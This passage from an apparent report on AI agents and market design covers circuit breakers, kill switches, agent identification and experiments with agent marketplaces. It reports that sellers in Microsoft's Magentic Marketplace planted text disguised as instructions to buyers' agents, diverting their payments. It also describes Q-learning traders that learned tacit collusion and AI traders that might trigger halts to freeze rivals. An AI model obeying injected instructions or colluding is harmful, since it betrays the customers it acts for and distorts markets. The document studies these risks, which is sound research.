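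Evidence on the effect of publishing fuel prices is mixed. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) found that stations' margins in Chile rose by roughly a tenth after the government put prices online, and rose most where drivers seldom compared them. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter) found that margins in Germany fell after disclosure began. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on whether drivers or sellers make more use of the data. Where customers don't need current, detailed information, a government can avoid the problem by giving regulators the records at once and the public an older or less detailed version. This doesn't suit petrol, because drivers need current prices to find the cheapest station.

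### Identifying an AI agent

AI agents are harder to trace than share orders, which come from an account, or petrol prices, which come from a station at a fixed address. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino both work at Fewsats, a company that builds payment tools for agents. Their paper *Beyond the Sum* (2025) points out that an owner can copy an agent perfectly and start or end copies in an instant. It also describes how online services assume a human customer who picks a password, types in a card number and enters a code sent to a phone. An agent that works through its owner's login leaves the same trace as its owner.

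Suppose a kettle merchant runs a hundred copies of one agent to negotiate with a hundred suppliers, and one copy agrees to an absurd price. The supplier needs to know which copy agreed, on whose behalf, and whether it had permission. The name of the underlying model doesn't help, because thousands of other merchants use the same model.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for AI agents, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would travel with an agent's requests to show that an agent is acting, and could link to details such as who developed the agent and who is responsible for it. Logs would record the agent's inputs and actions. The proposal covers different levels of detail because a full log of a personal assistant's work would expose much of its owner's life. Full logs would also let a few large companies that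 host many agents see everyone else's business in detail. The dispute over the US audit trail suggests a possible compromise, in which the agent carries a code and the company that issued the code keeps the owner's name.

### Which agent, and which step?

Developers call the detailed log of an agent's run a trace. It lists each input to the model, the text the model produced, the tools it used and their results, and any messages to other agents. When one company runs all the agents, traces meet most of the five requirements without much effort, so they are a good test of how much complete records help people understand what happened.

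An investigator can find the entry where something went wrong without finding the cause. For example, one agent might estimate demand for a kettle, a second choose a price of $2.49 and a third post it. The second agent chose the price, but the error may lie in the first agent's estimate, from which the second reasoned correctly.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. They collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, had experts mark the responsible agent and the decisive step, and asked language models to find both. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Models that read the whole log at once were better at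 finding the agent, while those that went through it step by step were better at finding the step.

A second test gave a similar result. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used 148 traces in which experts had marked and classified the errors. The strongest model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the location and type of errors.

Accuracy improved when researchers made the model reason about causes. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model propose a cause, specify a correction, and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. The model found the step that caused the failure 47.5% of the time on logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 16.7% for the standard approach. On logs from more complex systems designed by people, it did so 29.3% of the time, compared with 12.1%. All these tests used models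 from 2025, and current ones may well do better. But every method used the same logs, so the low scores did not come from missing records.

The correction in that experiment was only hypothetical. Developers can sometimes test a correction by restarting the run from the suspect step with a different action and seeing whether the task succeeds. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such replays to produce training examples for a small model, which then outperformed much larger ones at finding the source of failures. Nobody could do this for May 6, 2010, because a rerun would have needed every other trader's program in the state it was in that afternoon. The same problem arises when an agent bargains with other companies' agents, because its owner can replay its side of the conversation but can't reproduce how the others would have answered.

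## Halts, limits and market design

An exchange can stop trading without knowing why prices are falling. Many rules for machine-run markets similarly require little understanding of the market. They set a limit on price, order size or speed and apply it to every program, whatever its strategy. But malfunctions and bad news can both trigger these limits, so the limits sometimes stop trading that should have continued.

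### Halting the whole market

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell almost 23% in a day. Under the current rules, according to JD Supra, trading in shares, options and futures stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, unless the fall comes after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pause gives people time to look for news, check their losses and decide whether to buy.

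The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip during the Flash Crash of 2010, because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow and the Dow fell a little over 9%. Supporters of halts often cite the five-second pause on the futures exchange that day, since prices began to recover soon afterwards. But this was a single event, and some buyers might have returned without the pause.

Until 2020 the market-wide breaker had tripped only once, in 1997, according to the law firm Sidley (2020). It then tripped four times in eight trading days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The first three times, prices rebounded slightly after the pause and then fell further. The fourth time, the S&P 500 still closed more than 5% down. These falls don't show that the halts failed, because a halt should not prevent a justified fall, and lower prices may have been correct when much of the world economy was closing.

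The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that operate the breakers, examined trades and quotes around the four halts. On average, after trading resumed, returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Investment Executive reported that the study also found a wider gap between bids and offers, which made trading more expensive after a halt. All four halts came from one crisis, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

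Three of the four halts came almost as soon as the share market opened. Futures had already fallen overnight, when a different limit applied to them. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a paper by the trading firm Optiver, proposes giving futures the same kind of halt at night as during the day, and measuring the fall in shares from the opening auction instead of the previous close. The second change would prevent a halt seconds after the opening but allow larger falls. If shares opened 6.5% down, they could fall another 7% before trading stopped, for a total fall of 13%.

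### Price bands on single shares

A market-wide breaker does not trigger when a single share trades at one cent while the index is down only slightly. Since 2013, US exchanges have also used price bands, in a system called limit up-limit down. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, and no trade can happen outside it. If the best bid or offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. With Accenture at $40, the band would have blocked any sale below $38.

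The bands had their hardest test on August 24, 2015, when fears about China's economy had set off a worldwide fall in share prices. SEC staff found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the swings worse, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds and similar products, which hold a basket of securities and trade like company shares. Investors had over $2 trillion in them in the United States, up from $237 billion in 2004, according to NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity*.

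Financial Advisor reported more than 1,000 trading halts across 327 of these products. They accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, by an estimate an SEC commissioner cited, and some traded far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media. Market makers normally close such a gap by buying the underpriced fund and selling the shares it holds. But some of those shares had not opened or were paused, so market makers could neither value the holdings reliably nor sell them.

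The bands can also delay a recovery. Suppose a fund with a basket worth $100 opens at $75 because many investors have sent orders to sell at any price. The bands were twice as wide as usual just after the opening, so assume a 10% band. The fund's price can rise to $82.50 before a pause. If it reopens there, the next upper limit is $90.75, and the one after that is $99.83. Getting back to $100 then takes three pauses, which last at least 15 minutes in total, even if every trader knows what the basket is worth.

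The safety rules contributed to this emergent failure. Each pause followed the rules, but pauses in the shares made the funds harder to price, and pauses in the funds kept their prices wrong for longer. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen trading in a paused share.

### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

A halt could also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. An investor who needs cash today and sees the index down 6% may sell at once, before a halt at 7% makes selling impossible. If many people reason this way, their sales deepen the fall to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect.

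In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market early on January 4, its first day in use, and again on January 7, when the market reached the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening from the first pause. Regulators suspended the breaker after four days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, offers a theoretical explanation, using a model in which a breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they near the threshold, which raises the chance of reaching it.

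The World Federation of Exchanges found the opposite in the United States in March 2020, where traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt. The two cases are compatible because a seller who failed to sell before a halt in New York had to wait 15 minutes, while one in Shanghai was stuck until the next day. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so after the first pause everyone knew the market might soon close. The size of the magnet effect probably depends on how much a halt harms the people it locks in.

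### Checks before an order leaves

Halts act after prices have moved, whereas pre-trade checks block a bad order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to run such checks on orders from their clients and from their own programs. The checks require no information about why an order was placed. The software rejects an order if it is far too large, repeats earlier orders, is priced far from the market, or would take the client over a credit limit.

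Knight Capital's losses in August 2012 came after the rule took effect. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the faulty trades, but had not connected this limit to the system sending the orders. Before the market opened, that system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

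A partial check can still prevent most of the damage. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's software blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had clicked through a pop-up with 711 warnings, most of them visible only if he scrolled down. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. A limit on order size that nobody could override would have been more useful than the warnings.

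European rules also require firms to test a trading algorithm outside the live market before using it, and again after a substantial change. Such a test might have revealed the disused function on Knight's eighth server. Testing is much less likely to reveal how the algorithm will interact with thousands of others, because the test market contains only the behavior its builders thought to include. The fund's program of May 6, 2010, would have passed a test in which rising volume came from long-term buyers.

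If the checks fail, a firm can use a kill switch, which cancels its outstanding orders and blocks new ones. European rules require firms to have one, and many exchanges can also cut off a member. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so using a kill switch after five minutes would have prevented most of the loss. But the switch doesn't close positions. A market maker that has bought shares and sold futures to offset the risk still has both positions, and can't adjust either until someone turns the system back on.

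### Auctions instead of races

The rules above leave continuous trading in place. A frequent batch auction would change the market's clock, which is what Cramton and colleagues proposed to end the race for speed. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second without revealing them, and then fill all the orders it can at a single price. Suppose three buyers and three sellers send these orders during one interval:

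| Buyers | Highest price | Sellers | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 shares | $100.05 | 200 shares | $99.99 |
| 200 shares | $100.02 | 300 shares | $100.02 |
| 400 shares | $100.01 | 300 shares | $100.04 |

The exchange looks for the price at which the most shares can trade. At $100.01, buyers want 900 shares but sellers offer only 200. At $100.03, sellers offer 500 but buyers want only 300. At $100.02, buyers want 500 and sellers offer 500, so 500 shares trade at that price. The buyer who would have paid $100.05 also pays $100.02, and it doesn't matter whose order came first.

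The market maker in the earlier example had an outdated offer of 100 shares at $100.02 after news that the share was worth $100.10. In continuous trading with four snipers, it lost $6.40 on average each time this happened. In the auction, it has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it needs a millisecond to react, it is too late only when the news arrives in the last hundredth of the interval. Even then, the four snipers want 400 shares and only 100 are for sale, so they outbid one another until the price reaches about $100.10. The market maker loses almost nothing, so it no longer needs to charge ordinary investors for its losses to snipers.

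Batch auctions would also make precise clocks less important, since investigators would not need to know who acted first within an interval. But they would not bring back buyers who have left. In the 14 seconds when fast traders passed E-mini contracts among themselves, there would have been 140 auctions with the same few orders to buy. An exchange that switches to batch auctions alone may also lose customers to rivals that execute trades immediately.

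Taiwan made the opposite change on March 23, 2020, when its stock exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko found in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* that trading became cheaper after the switch. That counts against slow auctions, but less clearly against auctions every tenth of a second, because Taiwan's interval was fifty times as long. The switch also came in the worst weeks of the pandemic panic, which makes its effect harder to separate from the markets' recovery.

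Bad weather created another natural experiment. In 2011 and 2012, only a few firms could use the microwave links between Chicago and New York, and heavy rain or snow disrupted the signal. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that trading costs fell when the weather removed these firms' speed advantage. The effect disappeared once more firms could buy access to fast links. This supports the claim that unequal speed raises investors' costs, but the study did not test auctions as a remedy.

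### Speed bumps and message fees

A speed bump is a deliberate delay in an exchange's system. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which takes 350 microseconds. A delay that is equal for everyone doesn't change which firm wins each race. The delay matters because IEX can update the prices of certain orders already on its book without delay, before a sniper's order arrives.

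Other exchanges delay only some traders. From 2015, TSX Alpha in Canada imposed a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that accepted a posted price, while firms posting new quotes could avoid it. The delay gives market makers time to withdraw outdated quotes before faster traders can exploit them, but also to withdraw when they see a large investor buying elsewhere. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that trading costs rose across the Canadian market, while *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada paper, found no market-wide effect. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

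A fee on messages charges traders instead of delaying them. If a market maker changes its quotes 1,000 times for every trade, a fee of a hundredth of a cent per change adds up to 10 cents a trade, or 5% of the $2 the market maker earns on 100 shares at a four-cent spread. It can pass on the cost or change its quotes less often, which lets snipers trade against its outdated quotes more often. Both responses widen the spread.

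In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began to charge trading firms according to the number of messages they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that message traffic fell by about 30% and spreads rose by 9%. The Oslo exchange's fee of the same year applied only to traders who sent more than 70 orders for each trade, and it didn't count some orders that help other investors. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots*, found that traders sent fewer orders per trade, while spreads and the number of shares on offer hardly changed. A fee can therefore reduce message traffic without making trading more expensive, but the Norwegian evidence does not show that investors benefited.

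### A breaker for AI trading?

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in a speech on June 30, 2026 whether markets with AI agents need new controls of this kind (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. If many agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could deepen a fall in prices.

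She also said that relying on a person to approve every action such agents take "is unlikely to be realistic". Someone who spends 30 seconds on each approval gets through 960 in an eight-hour day, while a single trading program can send that many orders in a second.

Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a research question, which the Bank is studying with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements using simulated markets. Seers (2026) described the speech as a departure for officials, who had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

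The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took a more gradual approach in November. It judged that agents still had a limited role in the most important parts of finance, and it wanted safeguards to grow as agents gained authority and independence (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Only 2% of firms in a recent official survey had agents with broad autonomy. Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of quotes (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

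A circuit breaker that stopped only AI trading would be difficult to design. Existing breakers respond to prices, which everyone can see, but this one would have to identify which orders came from AI models. Europe's algorithm codes alone would not show that. Halting AI trading could also spread disruption. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this advisory group, drawn largely from banks and technology firms, worried that a kill switch might also block payments when it shut off a system. Some also asked whether AI trading posed any new risk compared with older algorithms, and others replied that learned models are less predictable.

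### Halts that machines can game

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. He doubts the breakers will work as well against AI traders that understand the market better than the people who write its rules, because such traders could exploit the halts.

He suggests that AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect by selling just before a halt, trigger a halt to freeze their rivals, or prepare for the auction that reopens trading. To see how freezing rivals could be profitable, suppose a share trades at $38.20 and its lower limit is $38. A program that has bet against a related fund sells enough shares to push the price down to the limit and hold it there for 15 seconds, which stops trading in the share for five minutes. Rivals that own the share can't sell it, so they sell the fund instead, and the program's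 bet gains. Whether this works depends on the cost of pushing the price down, which is low when few buyers are left.

Brunnermeier offers no data on such behavior. Deliberately triggering a halt could also be illegal market manipulation. If a person had planned it, an audit trail would help to prove it. Manipulation would be harder to prove if a program had learned the strategy from its results and its owner didn't know about it.

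Brunnermeier's objection to a market-wide kill switch applies even without clever opponents. Switching off AI trading would interrupt hedges halfway, prompt demands for more collateral, and remove the firms that supply most of the quotes. If people can't replace those firms, regulators will not dare to use the switch, and traders will know it. He compares this to a country that can't shut down electronic payments because it has let its cash machines and cash deliveries dwindle.

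The argument is much weaker for a single firm, and regulators can credibly threaten to disconnect one the size of Knight. The threat becomes less credible as more of the market runs on the program they would disconnect, and is least credible when every large firm uses the same model. Rajan adds that AI might keep buying when people panic, in which case disconnecting it would remove the traders who were supporting the market.

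### The price of a fallback

Brunnermeier's main alternative is to split the market. Slow, simple orders would trade on one venue and fast, AI-dominated orders on another, so that people could go on trading if the machines failed. He compares this to the watertight compartments of a ship. The slow venue would also keep people in practice and make a kill switch for the fast one more credible.

A slow venue kept as a fallback attracts fewer quotes, so trading there is more expensive even on ordinary days. If the spread is 4 cents on the fast venue and 10 cents on the slow one, buying 100 shares costs $3 more on the slow venue, because a buyer pays half the spread. The investor pays that $3 while everyone benefits from the fallback, so few will choose the slow venue without a subsidy or an obligation. Regulation NMS has pushed US trading toward fast venues since 2005.

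Capacity is another problem. If the slow venue handled 5% of normal volume and all trading moved there in a crisis, it would face twenty times its usual load. A smaller surge on May 6, 2010 overwhelmed the market makers who had gone back to trading by hand. A slow venue might keep essential trades going, but it could not replace the fast one. It would also need a way to exclude machines. An auction every few minutes would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on software.

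Brunnermeier also favors simple, strict rules over finely tuned ones, because every exception gives a cleverer opponent something to exploit. He cites a theoretical result that an employer who doesn't know all the options open to a worker gets the best guaranteed outcome by paying a fixed share of output rather than an elaborate bonus. He admits that blunt rules penalize good and bad risks alike. A flat limit on borrowing, for example, treats a holder of short-term government bonds the same as a speculator in cryptocurrency.

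Blunt rules can be gamed too. A halt at 7% is the kind of simple rule he expects AI traders to exploit. He recommends that central banks use genuine randomness within announced bounds. An exchange could copy this by drawing its threshold at random each day from between 6% and 8%. A program could no longer sell just ahead of a known threshold, but nervous investors might start rushing to sell at 6%.

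Requiring human authorization for trades above a threshold would make a person responsible for the largest ones. If the threshold is too high, programs act unchecked when it matters, and if it is too low, people approve everything without looking. Brunnermeier's deeper objection is that a person who can't understand a trade approves it blindly, and so becomes liable without gaining control. The Citigroup trader clicked through 711 warnings even though he could have understood the order. A program can also stay under a threshold by splitting its orders, as pension funds' brokers already do. A $1 million threshold would miss 10,000 purchases of $5,000 each, worth $50 million in total, unless the rule added them up.

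Brunnermeier suggests shifting the burden of proof and making firms liable for outcomes when collusion leaves no messages or readable intentions. This would cover the kettle sellers whose programs had arrived at a high price on their own, whom competition law mostly does not reach. It would also punish some innocent firms, since rising costs can push prices up together, and a small merchant may not be able to prove what its rented software was doing. In a crash, liability could drive away the firms that the market needs, because a market maker might be blamed for later trades if it kept quoting but not if it left early.

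He would rather make collusion difficult in the first place. Batch auctions, random auction times and less detailed public data would make it harder to see who had undercut whom, which would slow retaliation. Regulators could also require firms to use different kinds of trading models. Less detailed data would also hinder outside researchers.

His most demanding proposal is that nobody should release an AI model or an AI-based financial product until the supervisor has a more capable model. This would delay every release, and the supervisor would have to obtain its model from the companies it supervises or build one at enormous cost.

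Rajan thinks that such changes need more experience and debate. Besides capital and collateral requirements, he points to existing limits on a firm's size and borrowing. A trading firm with $100 million of its own money and a borrowing limit of ten times that amount can hold at most $1.1 billion of shares, whatever its programs have learned. The limit also applies on ordinary days, so the firm misses trades it could otherwise make, and investors are worse off too if it quotes fewer shares as a result.

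## Markets of AI agents

Financial firms already use AI agents widely, but very few let them trade or make payments without a person's approval. Surveys and company figures give a fair picture of what agents do now. How they would behave if they mostly dealt with one another is much less certain, because the evidence comes from small experiments and simulations.

### What firms let agents do

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey on the subject. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

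| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little supervision | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, so the 80% includes firms that also have agents with more freedom. The 2% is about two firms. Agents most often help with coding and office work. No more than 9% of firms had, or expected to have within a year, agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

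These percentages count every firm equally, regardless of how much business it does. One large market maker with autonomous agents might affect the share market a great deal, while two small insurers with them would hardly affect it, and the percentages would not show the difference. The firms also described their own systems, and only about half of the respondents answered the detailed questions.

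A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cited by CIO Dive, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That would be about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two surveys use the word "autonomy". An agent that can reset a customer's password under fixed rules has some autonomy, but it would fall in the 46% row of the British survey.

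Large trading firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. These firms still use conventional trading programs to split up orders and send them to the market.

Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, 凤凰网 reported. Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore disrupt many firms at once, even if none of them lets an AI agent trade.

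The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 26, 2026) connects these shared suppliers with the growing abilities of agents. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". Business Quarter reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was also worried about deposits. Suppose 500,000 customers of one bank each have £4,000 in savings and an agent that looks for the best rate. If a rival raises its rate one evening, £2 billion could leave the bank by morning. This would be an emergent failure, because every agent would have done what its owner wanted.

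Some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. It is also unsettled who should compensate a customer when an agent makes a bad payment.

### Agents for small investors

Small investors can already give an agent more freedom than most banks give theirs. By September 2026, the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). It is hard to tell from the number of accounts how much money the agents control. If each account held $10,000, the total would be $1.5 billion, about as much as US share markets trade in half a minute. That is too little to move the whole market, but if many of the agents bought or sold a small company's shares together, they could move the share price.

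More people use AI for advice than let it trade. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that in a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, 62% had used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% had used them to help with decisions about a portfolio. About a quarter named herding as a concern. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, who sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading agents in June, also named herding as a concern.

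Shopping agents need a way to pay. In 2025 Google launched a payment protocol for agents that it had developed with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The agent presents a digitally signed "mandate", which is meant to prove that its owner authorized the purchase. This broad support shows that companies expect agents to make payments, but it does not measure how many they make.

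### Ordering dinner in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built, in which language models acted for both buyers and sellers. Customers' agents ordered Mexican food from restaurants' agents in one version and hired building contractors in another. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers invented all the customers, menus and prices, and ran each experiment five times.

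A customer's agent could search for businesses, send messages, receive offers and pay. It did not know at first which restaurants had what its customer wanted, and the restaurants did not know the customer's budget. The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V · F − P

*P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price. Suppose a customer wants flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and flautas cost $11 on average, so *V* is $22. A $10 order at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores $12, while a $9 order at one without it scores −$9. An agent that looks only for the lowest price can therefore do worse than one that buys nothing.

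The leading commercial models, even when they had to write their own searches, beat a simple program that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored everything else. When each agent received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. These results support the main argument for such markets, that agents can easily ask questions people would not bother to phone about.

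When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents' habit of accepting early offers was partly to blame. An agent that writes to ten restaurants, three of them suitable, and accepts the first offer it receives has a 30% chance of ordering from a suitable one. In a separate test with three offers, the agents chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors.

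A market like this could start another race for speed. A restaurant would gain more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices, much as a trading firm gains from a faster cable. But taking the first offer is a mistake only if a later one might be better. In the companion test, which varied the order of search results, the three businesses were identical. If their offers were identical too, the customer would have gained nothing by waiting, and the test shows that agents don't wait but not how often they miss a better deal.

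Some restaurants in the experiment cheated by adding to their descriptions invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the false instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. The deception was in ordinary language that a person could have read and dismissed, unlike the false data that advertising bots send.

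All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well compare offers more carefully. A bigger limitation is that none of the agents learned from experience. A restaurant could not discover that speed brought in more business and invest in it, nor could two restaurants notice each other's prices and stop competing. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave when they are new to a market, but not what the market would look like after a year, when sellers had adapted to the buyers' weaknesses.

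### Claude as a shopkeeper

The AI company Anthropic has tested its Claude models with real goods and real money. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system, while people from the testing firm Andon Labs filled the shelves.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. Claude also sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts.

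Later that year Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper in check. The chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and the two agents sometimes chatted through the night about eternal transcendence. A human manager might have been just as lenient for other reasons, but this one probably shared the shopkeeper's eagerness to please, because both agents ran on Claude.

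Each of these trials involved a single shop, whose customers were colleagues who enjoyed tricking it. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let agents trade with one another. Each of 69 employees had $100 to spend and a Claude agent that bought and sold personal belongings on their behalf. The agents negotiated 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, about $22 each, without asking the employees to approve the terms.

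Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better prices, but the people with the weaker one did not seem to notice. They had little chance to, because a person who sells a bicycle for $40 does not find out that another agent would have got $60 for it. Similarly, when sellers' programs coordinate, shoppers do not see the price they would otherwise have paid. Anthropic's market was small and friendly, and all the participants were its employees. Strangers would have more reason to cheat, and a business that sold bicycles every day would soon learn which agents were easy to beat.

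### Traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, describes the best-known simulation of the collusion that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England warned about. The simulated traders are Q-learning programs like those that learned to charge high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but they choose how much to buy or sell instead of setting prices.

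Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If they buy more, they earn less on each share.

| | Each buys | Price rises by | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 333 shares | $6.67 | $1,111 |
| Holding back | 250 shares | $5.00 | $1,250 |

Both traders earn more if each buys 250 shares than if each buys 333. But if one buys only 250, the other can earn even more, $1,406, by buying 375, so competition normally drives both to 333. This example leaves out the random orders of other investors and a market maker that adjusts its prices to what it sees, both of which Dou and colleagues included.

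The programs learned two ways to hold back without communicating. In the first, which worked when other investors' orders were fairly predictable, a program took a large price move as a sign that its rival had probably bought too much. It then traded aggressively for a while, which cost both programs money and so discouraged cheating. A petrol station that matches its neighbor's price cut discourages further cuts in the same way.

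When other investors' orders were very erratic, a program could not detect cheating, but it still avoided large orders because of a flaw in how it learned. A large order sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The program then gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected to reflect that they are profitable on average. When good luck makes an order's score too high, the program keeps placing that order and soon corrects the score. Two programs with this flaw both end up trading too cautiously.

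A regulator would need different remedies for the threats and the learning flaw. Making trading less transparent could disrupt the threats, because programs would have more trouble identifying cheaters. It would not help against the learning flaw, which appears when the market is noisy. A better-designed rival could profit from that flaw, as it could from the pricing programs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's reanalysis.

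Other investors lose in either case. The price moves only $5 toward the share's true value instead of $6.67, so people who rely on the price learn less from it. This gives some support to Brunnermeier's worry about prices, although in the simulation the price is less informative because traders hold back, not because anyone fails to understand them.

The simulation does not show that trading firms' programs coordinate today. Its traders learned over very many rounds, in a market whose rules never changed, against rivals that learned the same way. In a real market, new firms arrive, owners replace programs that underperform, and a firm with a better method would have a strong incentive to exploit its rivals' caution. Language models also learn differently from Q-learning programs. They start with a great deal of information about trading, which may help them avoid the learning flaw but may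 also include the reasons that holding back is profitable.

### A million clients with two opinions

Hall also warned that agents could amplify price swings. This would be most likely if many agents made the same decisions at the same time, which they might do because they run on the same models. Such a market would be a monoculture, like the replanted forests of Prussia and Saxony.

The usual way to measure it is to ask how many independent decision-makers a group is worth. If *N* agents have views with an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

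N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would make the ten worth ten independent forecasters and 1 would make them worth a single forecaster.

Kohli applied this formula to automated wealth management, in which an agent reads the news, forms a view, proposes a portfolio and carries out the trades for each client. Three numbers determine the correlation. The chance that two clients use the same provider is 66% if providers' shares match those of consumer chatbots, where the largest had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026. Models from different providers also agree to some extent, and Kohli puts the part of their views that they share at 48%. Finally, 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from the client's own circumstances.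 The average correlation is therefore

ρ = (1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

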